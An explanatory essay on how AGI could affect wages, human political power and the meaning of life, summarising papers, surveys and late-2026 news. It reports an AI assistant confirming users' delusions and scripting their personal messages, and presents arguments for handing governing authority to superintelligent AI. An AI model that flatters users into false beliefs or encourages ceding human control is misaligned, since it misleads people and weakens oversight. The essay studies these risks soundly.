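In Restrepo's model, however, workers don't get poorer. He proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI by imagining a zone where a group of workers carries on without it. They could produce as much there as they did before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much to keep them. The proof requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce resources, but a zone without AGI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centers for both. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AGI to increase the supply of both. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the gain to workers "much less assured". They point out that he compares full automation with none, whereas real workers would start from an economy that is already partly automated.

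Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* works out what scarce land could do. Its model treats AGIs as additional workers. If labor and capital both grow *n*-fold while the amount of land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of

*n*^(−*c*),

where *c* is land's share of income. With *c* at 5%, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages by about 30% and a trillionfold one by 75%. Better technology pushes the other way, and the essay expects it to keep wages up for many years, until innovation runs into physical limits. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the survivors became scarcer. AGIs may need less energy than a human body, so they could go on working at wages on which a person would starve. The essay guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century. Even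 then, people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

The outlook for wages improves if machines can't do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that one essential physical task stays beyond them. Output is then proportional to

*C*^(1−β) × *P*^β,

where *C* is thinking work, *P* is physical work and β is the weight of the physical part. If β is 0.2, people keep 20% of all income however much thinking the machines do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity instead. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks for people to move on to, but they collapse if machines reach the hardest task people can do.

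*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people "will indeed be missed", because somebody has to check the machines' work and answer for it when it goes wrong. If so, the person whose approval takes up 99% of the time in an otherwise fast process could be its most valuable worker. But owners would have a strong incentive to automate the checking too, and Restrepo's first assumption implies that they could. The need for someone to be liable may last longer, because harmed customers want someone to sue, but that could be a company with very few employees.

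Workers' pay during the transition depends on how automation unfolds. In Restrepo's model, if computing is scarce, total wages rise smoothly, though some workers lose ground for a while. If know-how is scarce, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when a program can do the last task that only people could do. It also matters which tasks are automated first. Imas cites research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on two examples. Accounting software took over the simple parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining clerks were more skilled and better paid. Inventory systems took over the harder parts of warehouse work, which created more jobs at lower pay. Autor and Thompson's sequel, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), also considers a future in which machines leave human expertise with no economic value.

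Automation may be slow even where it is possible. Thompson and his co-authors cite an estimate that, in jobs computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper than machines for decades even if the machines' costs halved every year. Their other example is now outdated. In 2025 they used ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI scored 16% and the average person 62%, to show how much computing some tasks demand. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

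### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced most of them. Noahpinion explains that feed was getting cheaper when motor vehicles arrived. But horses also used city land for stables and the time of the people who looked after them, and owners found better uses for both. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

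The comparison with horses fails in one important respect, because horses own nothing and many people own homes, land, shares or a pension. When a horse's work no longer covered its keep, its owner decided whether it lived. A person whose labor is worth nothing could still collect dividends from the machines that replaced them, and landowners get richer if data centers drive up the price of land. People can also vote. Smith expects governments to tax the owners of AI or limit its energy use long before citizens starve, although voters may find it harder to get their way once their work no longer matters.

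Property protects only people who own some. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make ownership increasingly unequal. A laborer with no savings, in a poor country with no AI companies to tax, is in a position much closer to the horse's.

Human workers also differ from horses because people often care whether a person is looking after them. People who wanted a cart moved did not care whether a horse or an engine pulled it.

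### Work people want from other people

Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, calls this kind of work the relational sector. *What will be scarce?* includes teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy and hotel staff in the sector, and counts nearly 50 million American jobs in such fields. Imas expects the sector to grow as AI makes people richer. The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Starbucks could easily automate making coffee, and it tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more machines. It decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store.

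The 50 million is probably too high a count of jobs that need a human, since it covers everyone in those fields, including staff whom customers never meet. Imas himself told Patel that talking to patients isn't the main part of a doctor's job. A machine could handle the insurance forms and leave the doctor to deliver the diagnosis. The profession might then survive with fewer doctors, or the same number might spend more time with each patient.

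Some roles depend more on who fills them than on how well they perform. Fans watch human chess players although programs play far better. A priest who hears confession is a fellow sinner, and a juror or member of parliament has to live under the same laws as everyone else. Greater capability doesn't help a machine meet those requirements. But some of these roles need few people, since a country needs only a few hundred members of parliament and one chess match can entertain millions.

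Care could employ many more people, because looking after someone takes so much of another person's time. Suppose everyone wanted an hour of somebody's undivided attention each day. A carer who worked 35 hours a week could serve five people, so meeting this demand would employ a fifth of the population. If people spent that hour in classes of 20 instead, it would employ one person in 100, and in audiences of 1,000, one in 5,000. Nearly half of all Americans work today, so even an hour of individual attention a day for everyone would replace only part of current employment.

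Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much people will pay for human-made work. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist but only 21% to one made with AI, perhaps because bidders felt that a machine could always produce another. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no preference for human work in a market for simple computer games. Human designers improved each game over three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. They competed against an AI that sent the same agent a single message and could not test the result. Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of amateurs. The AI also beat professionals, who had predicted before seeing its idea that their own games would sell for 17 cents more.

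Telling buyers who had designed a game made no real difference. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. But an AI had also written the code for the human designers' games, and buyers never met the designers. The games therefore lacked the connection to a particular artist that a unique print gives its owner. The study is good evidence against a general loyalty to human ideas, at least in games, but little evidence about whether a patient would accept a robot nurse.

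### Would the demand last?

The economist Philip Trammell takes the case for human work further than most before rejecting it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he shows that even a mild taste for human performances could in theory push labor's share of income toward 100%. Someone with a warehouse full of cars, clothes and food would rather have one concert ticket than twice as much of everything else. If machines produced only more of the same goods, people would eventually spend nearly all their money on human performances.

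Trammell objects that machines will also invent new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people buy cars and smartphones, and wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP in the United States. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as competitors kept inventing new sodas.

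Human services also take up the customer's time. Most people wouldn't ride a slow, bumpy horse to work even if it were free, and Trammell thinks they may come to feel the same about human drivers and human mountain guides. Restrepo makes a similar point by asking whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch.

Imas replies that he never claimed labor's overall share would hold up, only that human services would remain a substantial part of the economy. He thinks demand for them is hard to satisfy because people want what others can't have. Trammell responds in the comments that today's rich are a poor guide to future spending, since they choose among today's goods. He adds that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on performers.

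That argument is strong for singers but weaker for nurses. Spending on care and teaching has grown with wealth, but until now patients and pupils had no alternative to humans, so the growth doesn't show what they would choose if they had one. A smaller share of income for labor needn't mean poverty. If the economy grew a hundredfold, total wages could double even as labor's share fell from 60% to 1.2%.

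### The American labor market in late 2026

Ricardo himself came to fear that machines would cause mass unemployment. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that machines did take over the jobs Ricardo had in mind, but the share of prime-age Americans employed in 2026 was the highest since 2000. Ricardo hadn't foreseen that when goods became cheaper, people would spend the savings on new services.

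AI has not put Americans out of work in large numbers. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the figures for the previous two months. November's loss doesn't mean much, because the survey's margin of error is over 100,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0% partly because people left the labor force, which shrank by a million in a year. That could reflect retirement, lower immigration or people giving up looking for work. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation, while an economist quoted by Rainey thinks employers are running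 out of people to hire.

The details don't clearly support any one theory. Health care gained 17,000 jobs, but leisure and hospitality, which Imas also expects to do well, lost 31,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, partly because of investment in AI, so for now AI is creating some jobs as well as threatening others. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, which left the average worker slightly worse off.

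Productivity figures also suggest gradual change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would probably be rising much faster.

Labor's share of income looks more like Restrepo's prediction. According to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the decline started long before language models. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses a broader measure that also counts the work of the self-employed, and reports a fall from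 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Imas mentions research suggesting that changes in accounting explain the apparent decline.

Workers can also earn more while labor's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would raise average wages while reducing labor's share, though some sectors could lose. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same result when AI replaces workers fairly easily but not too easily, because output then grows faster than pay.

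Workers can also lose income while unemployment stays low. Telephone companies automated their switchboards from about 1920 to 1940, and Imas says that most of the operators found other work at lower pay. A similar shift today would hardly show in the unemployment rate. To test Imas's prediction, economists would need to know how much extra customers will pay to have a person do each part of a job. He told Patel that nobody has collected those figures.

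## Would people still make the decisions that matter?

People whose work others depend on can refuse to do it, and that gives them power. In August 1991 hard-liners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leadership, and their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. Rulers have always had to allow for such refusals, since they cannot govern without soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. *Gradual Disempowerment* asks what would happen if they could. Its argument has five main steps:

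1. States, markets and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work and thought, so the systems depend on people less.
3. Votes and purchases then lose force too, and the systems drift away from what people want.
4. A loss of influence in one system weakens people's hold on the others.
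5. Together these losses can leave people permanently disempowered, even if no machine ever tries to seize power.

### Do institutions serve people because they depend on them?

The best evidence for the first step comes from rentier states, countries whose governments get most of their revenue from a source like oil rather than from their citizens. Such governments can ignore their citizens more easily, and many rentier states are autocracies. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position.

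Norway is an exception. It discovered oil in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it already had a strong parliament and independent courts, and its economy still depends on its people's work. Its history suggests that good institutions can survive when a country becomes less dependent on its citizens, but no country has yet stopped depending on them entirely.

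Governments also spend heavily on people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and severely disabled children, so dependence on people is not the only reason states treat them well. It is hard to say how much the other reasons would matter on their own, because most of these people vote or have relatives who vote, work and pay taxes.

In markets, people could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose out of every $100 spent in an economy, people spend $90 and automated companies spend $10 on things only machines use, such as chips. If people's spending doubles and the companies' spending grows a hundredfold, people spend $180 out of $1,180. They can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has dropped from 90% to about 15%, and most producers now cater to the automated companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this loss relative. The paper's worse case is absolute disempowerment,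 in which people can no longer secure even what they need to live.

The argument is weakest for culture. Until now, a song or an ideology could spread only if people repeated it, which put some limit on ideas that harmed the people who held them. AI can write, recommend and respond to cultural works without any person taking part. But the old limit was never very strict, since people spread many murderous ideologies before AI existed.

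### Does one loss lead to another?

As an example of the fourth step, a company that grows rich from AI can pay for lobbying and favorable media coverage, and the laws it obtains make it richer still. In the past, one system has often corrected another, as when voters obtained safety laws after factories maimed their workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time, which would leave no strong system to correct the others. The paper describes these links between systems but doesn't estimate how strong they are, so a reader can accept every link and still doubt that together they outweigh the corrections.

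The fifth step doesn't require a hostile AI, or anyone who wants it to happen. A company replaces its staff because its rivals have done so, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. Even if every AI did exactly what its user asked, no single user could stop people from losing influence, because each controls only a small part of the process. A manager who asks for lower costs gets lower costs, and has little reason to pay extra so that people elsewhere keep their influence.

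### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people would not stand by. He is a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, and he objects that such scenarios include the feedback that speeds up the slide but leave out the feedback that would slow it. He describes several kinds:

- People who feel threatened by a technology organize against it. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.
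- People who sense that someone is taking away a freedom often try to win it back, a response that psychologists call reactance. An AI that managed its users' lives too closely could provoke it.
- Countries differ. The European Union has strict AI laws and strong protection for workers, and China's Communist Party keeps a tight grip on companies, so a single worldwide slide is unlikely.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, possibly before superintelligence exists. If enough people believe the prediction that humans will be disempowered and act on it, they could keep it from coming true.

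There are already signs of this. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community. But 77% worried about electricity costs, so a lot of the opposition may have little to do with who governs.

His historical examples also suggest that timing matters. The Luddites could break machines, but employers could do without their labor, and the Luddites lost. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios could not make their shows without writers. A strike works only while someone depends on the strikers, and AI would remove that dependence. Workers therefore have the most leverage early on, when the danger is hardest to see. Voters would still have formal power that doesn't depend on their work, but a government with an automated army would have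 less to fear from ignoring them.

Jedlička concedes that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt might entrench the system it attacked. His critique is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly and uniformly, but it is less useful for predicting how a rough and uneven loss of power would end.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes remedies that require people to act, including measuring how much influence people still have, taxing revenue from AI, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and making democracy faster and more representative. But a country that adopts these remedies alone may fall behind those that don't, much as a company does if it waits for a slow human's approval.

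### Could people forget how to govern?

Resistance also requires people who understand what they are resisting. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments could lose such people. In its scenario, AI systems that compete for attention fill officials' days with dramatic events. Emergencies then draw money and experts away from slow-moving dangers, and skills for long-term planning fade. Elections and budgets continue as before, but AI systems keep pursuing the values people gave them decades earlier, and nobody has the expertise to revise those values.

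Sahoo puts the loss of skill into an equation. Let *C* be people's capacity to question and change what AI recommends, and *D* the share of decisions made without human deliberation. Each year

*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09),

where the 0.09 applies only in years when people don't use their capacity. If machines make every decision and nobody practices, capacity shrinks by 17% a year. It halves in less than four years, and after 18 years less than 4% remains. In Sahoo's simulations, governments pass the point of no return after about 18 years. A formal right to contest decisions delays this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term work delay it to about 38.

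The dates depend heavily on the assumed rates. Sahoo also tries rates from 3% to 15% for delegation and from 2% to 15% for disuse. Across these ranges, with total delegation and no practice, capacity would halve in anywhere from under 2 years to nearly 14. The equation has no term for training or recruitment, so capacity can fall or hold steady but never rise. Any constant level of delegation eventually reduces it to nothing. Much of the irreversibility that the model seems to demonstrate is therefore built into its assumptions.

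Some organizations already maintain skills they seldom use. Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners, so airlines make their pilots practice emergencies in simulators. Sahoo recommends that governments do something similar by reserving some important decisions for people, even if machines would decide better, so that people keep the ability to deliberate. Airlines have a strong motive to pay for practice because crashes are costly and public. A ministry may have a weaker motive, because its staff could gradually lose the ability to question its software without a visible failure for years.

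### The right to decide and the power to decide

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, writing about companies, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If a chief executive always follows an engineer's advice, the executive has formal authority but the engineer has real authority. A parliament could end up in the executive's position if AI systems advised its members and drafted laws too complex for any person to understand.

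An official might decide which bridges a country must close for repair, using recommendations from an AI system that studies sensor readings from thousands of bridges. The law lets her reject any recommendation, and she approves 99 out of 100. We can't tell from that figure who is in charge, because she might be recognizing good advice or approving whatever arrives. Her employer could find out by slipping in 100 recommendations that experts know to be wrong. If she rejects 90 of them, she has real authority, but if she rejects only one, as usual, her approval does nothing except make her the person to blame.

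She may lose real authority even if she isn't lazy. Suppose each decision is a yes or no, the system is right in 98% of cases, she is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 bridges, the numbers are as follows.

| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right | 882 | 98 |
| The system is wrong | 18 | 2 |

They disagree about 116 bridges, and the system is right about 98 of them. If she overruled it every time, she would correct 18 mistakes and add 98 new ones, so a conscientious official who noticed this would learn to defer.

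She could still be very useful. If she reached her own view before seeing the recommendation, and engineers inspected every bridge on which she and the system disagreed, they could catch 18 of the system's 20 mistakes with 116 inspections. But if she stops forming her own judgment because the system is nearly always right, there will be no disagreements to investigate and all 20 mistakes will go through. Sahoo suggests tracking how often officials challenge AI recommendations, but challenges might fall simply because the recommendations had improved. Planting errors, as in the bridge example, would be a better test.

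People can also hold real authority over a goal without being able to judge the means. An airline passenger can't fly the plane but does choose the destination. A minister could likewise decide how much risk of collapse the public should bear and leave the engineering to the machine. She would lose this authority if the system chose which options to show her and left out the one she would have preferred.

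The same thing could happen to a whole society. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described three frightening scenarios at a Federal Reserve event. He said people were working to prevent the first two, criminal misuse and a rogue AI. He didn't say the same about the third, in which society comes to rely on systems it can't understand and drifts in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone".

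### Who decides in conversations with AI?

Many people already consult AI about their own decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

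The study covers only disempowerment within a single situation. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill or taking advice doesn't count unless it leads to one of these problems. For example, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered by losing that skill.

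A person's deeper values rarely show in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. An AI model rated this potential in each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a severe case of distorted reality, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. In a severe case of distorted action, the user hands over decisions to Claude in many parts of life. Some users asked Claude to write every word of their romantic messages, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before replying.

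Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and the rates for value judgments and actions were lower still, though above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common on some subjects than others:

| Subject | Share with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
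| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Health and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Under 1% |

Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which kept the overall rate low. At Claude's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or filing documents. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report regrets.

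In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users had come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. Training an AI simply to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. The model neither clearly favored such replies nor discouraged them.

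The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

The AI that sorted the conversations agreed with human raters to within one level more than 95% of the time. That standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". The data come from a single company's product, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, without knowing what the user did next.

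The study tests only a small part of the argument about gradual disempowerment, since a man whom Claude has misled about his girlfriend still has his vote and his job. But one of the study's hypothetical examples shows how relying on AI in private could affect public decisions. A resident who wants to save a forest is short of time, so she asks an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates her view. If thousands of residents did the same, most of the opinions the council received would come from the AI rather than the residents.

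### Should people hand decisions over?

Some people think humanity should willingly give up many decisions to AI. Mills (2026) summarizes their reasoning in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. They argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Their usual example is driving, which kills about 40,000 people a year in the United States. If machine drivers caused a tenth as many deaths, insisting on human drivers would cause about 36,000 extra deaths a year.

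The writer Scott Alexander goes much further. In an essay quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), he says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They might simply ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent, and at what point most of humanity would have consented.

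The driving example supports handing over some decisions, but it has features that government lacks. Everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and statisticians can count them. The passenger still chooses where to go, and regulators can take an unsafe model off the road. In politics, people disagree about which results are good. A machine could work out what a pension reform would cost each generation, but nobody can measure how much the young owe the old.

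Opponents of a handover also value self-government for its own sake. Adults may make their own choices about marriage and religion even if a wise stranger would choose better for them, and many people feel their country should have the same freedom. Democracies delegate many decisions, for example to judges and central banks, but parliament can rewrite a central bank's mandate, and enough people outside the bank understand its work to know when it has gone wrong. Voters could consent to a permanent handover in a referendum, but people born later would not have consented.

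The risk of having no way back can be large enough to decide the matter even for someone who cares only about results. Suppose that handing a decision to AI has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 1 unit a year and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 10 units a year. If people can notice a failure and reverse the handover after one year, the expected result over 50 years is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 44.

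If they can't reverse it, the result is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 × 50 = −5.

The same machine is an excellent choice in the first case and a bad one in the second. Delay has disadvantages too, so based on these numbers it is better to hand over the decisions people can take back early, and the rest very slowly. People can take a decision back only if someone notices the failure and still knows how to do the job.

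### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies quarreled publicly over these arguments in late 2026. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, lectured at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). On November 18 OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), in which Ball notes that he speaks only for himself. Teslo heard much the same view from an employee of a large AI lab, who didn't want people to lose control but saw no other future once superintelligence arrived.

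On November 25, Mills reported that a view favoring a partial handover was common inside Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. The phrase "free will" in her headline reflects the critics' fear of where this would lead, but she did not report that any employee wanted to give it up.

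Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that he has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

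The rivals she quoted had not named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to Castro, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month.

Amodei answered the same day in a post on X. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would be worth the loss of legitimate government or self-determination. As Constantin reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026), he distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a particular task. He called handing over government "a terrible idea", as Altman had. His view of automating whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a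 cancer drug or writing software, was "mixed". He thought this clearly desirable in many cases because it would save lives, but said that some uses might have to slow down or stop to give people time to adapt to job losses. He also said that AI should not build its own successors with too little supervision.

He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's reply doesn't contradict much of it, since he described his own position and the report's main claim was about some of his employees.

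The public statements of Amodei, Altman and Wang therefore agree that AI should not govern. They leave open where a task ends and government begins. Designing a drug is a task, but deciding which patients get it first is partly a political choice, and so is distributing an economy's resources, as in Amodei's essay. Automating enough tasks can also amount to handing over government. A town council might let AI plan the bus routes, then set the fares, draft the budget and answer residents' complaints. The council would never have voted to give up governing the town, but the councillors might have little left to decide. To keep real authority, they would need to understand the budget well enough to reject it, and have staff who could write another.

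## Could life still be meaningful if nobody needed what people do?

A town councillor with nothing left to decide could still go home to a garden, a good dinner and her grandchildren. Suppose everyone lived like that, safe and comfortable, while machines did the work and governed well. The assumption is generous, but it shows what people might lose even if nothing went wrong. Many fear that their lives would no longer have a point. Their reasoning, the redundancy argument, has two premises and a conclusion:

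1. A life has meaning only if it makes a difference to something worthwhile.
2. Machines would make every such difference better than people could.
3. People would therefore make no difference, and their lives would have no meaning.

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that an end to scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him and gives a reason to take the warning more seriously now. In data from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be those that workers found least satisfying and meaningful. By 2023 that pattern had disappeared, because language models also threatened the work of teachers, therapists and senior executives.

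Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, once put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10% to 20%. She wrote that she felt worse than those odds alone would warrant, because she also found it hard to imagine life going well if people survived. She expected AI to end or badly disrupt writing, learning, pride in one's skills, and friendships in which people can be of use to each other, among other things. Some of her readers were excited by the same prospect. Another thought a future in which machines took over every human skill might be worse in many ways than sudden death.

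### Does meaning require making a difference?

The first premise depends on what counts as a difference. Suppose a surgeon saves 50 lives a year. If she had become a teacher, the hospital would have hired someone who saved 49, so strictly speaking, her choice of career saves one life a year. Yet few people would call the other 49 operations meaningless. Almost every worker has a possible replacement, so if meaning required being irreplaceable, most working lives would already lack it.

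But the hospital did need someone to do the work, and with good enough machines it no longer would. If 95% of the surgeon's patients survive and 99% of the machine's do, then for every 100 patients she insists on treating, four more die than if the machine had treated them. She can't keep her work meaningful just by carrying on with it. The redundancy argument is sound in cases where second-best work harms other people, because the decent thing is then to stop doing it.

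Philosophers disagree about whether a life can have meaning without useful results. Hammerton's (2024) review of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* describes Bostrom's reply to Thaddeus Metz, a prominent theorist of meaning in life who holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom says people can also orient themselves toward the good by loving and appreciating it, and asks why that isn't enough. A woman who spends the last year of her life listening to Bach and talking with old friends may produce nothing, but it would be odd to call that year meaningless.

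Vallor objects to ranking people by the problems they solve. At a conference in 2023 she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or self-reflection could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She believes today's AI has no inner life, which some philosophers would dispute, but her point about people holds either way. A father's love for his daughter isn't the solution to a problem, so a better problem-solver wouldn't make it pointless.

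Some traditions reject the first premise. Another review, *Book Review Deep Utopia*, notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and criticizes Bostrom for mentioning this idea only briefly when it seems stronger than his main arguments. The idea may not help someone who grew up believing that a good life is a useful one.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for if AI went well and human effort no longer served any practical purpose. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody has to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which no effort of any kind is necessary. Under shallow redundancy, a woman who no longer needs a job would still have to study to learn Spanish and exercise to get fit. Under deep redundancy, an AI could edit Spanish into her brain and tiny robots could condition her muscles while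 she slept.

Bostrom thinks people could cope with the loss of jobs by developing a leisure culture, which would educate them for hobbies, art, nature, games and conversation instead of employment. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that cheap robots could give ordinary people the kind of help that only aristocrats used to have. Some aristocrats used their freedom to study the stars and others drank. The essay says that neither leisure nor economic necessity guarantees a meaningful life.

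Bostrom worries more about deep redundancy. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking interview with Spencer Greenberg, he compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together. He asks whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs" without such tasks. The Independent describes his answer as "five rings of defence" against futility.

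| Ring | Example |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | Bliss beyond anything a drug can give, without the harm |
| Rich experience | Grasping quantum physics with an enhanced mind |
| Activity for its own sake | A walk with the dog |
| Artificial purpose | Climbing Mount Everest although nobody needs to |
| Ties to people and culture | Making a gift by hand for someone you love |

Bostrom told Greenberg that pleasure might be the single most important thing on the list, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried it. Pleasure and rich experience don't give people anything to do, but artificial purpose does. People could set themselves goals that rule out help from AI, just as golfers aim to get the ball in the hole but only by hitting it with a club.

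A goal that someone has made up can feel fake, so Bostrom also looks for purposes that come from outside the person. If Anna wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Anna herself to do something for him, no machine can do it in her place. In Greenberg's example, a couple may be disappointed if the best man lets an AI write his wedding speech, however good the speech is. Traditions can also depend on people taking part, since robots performing the rituals wouldn't keep a religion alive.

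These examples refute the second premise as it stands, because some differences depend on who makes them. An apology has to come from the person who did the wrong. Bostrom expects such reasons to count for more once urgent needs are gone. He calls them quiet values and compares them to stars, which are there in the daytime but can't be seen until the sun goes down.

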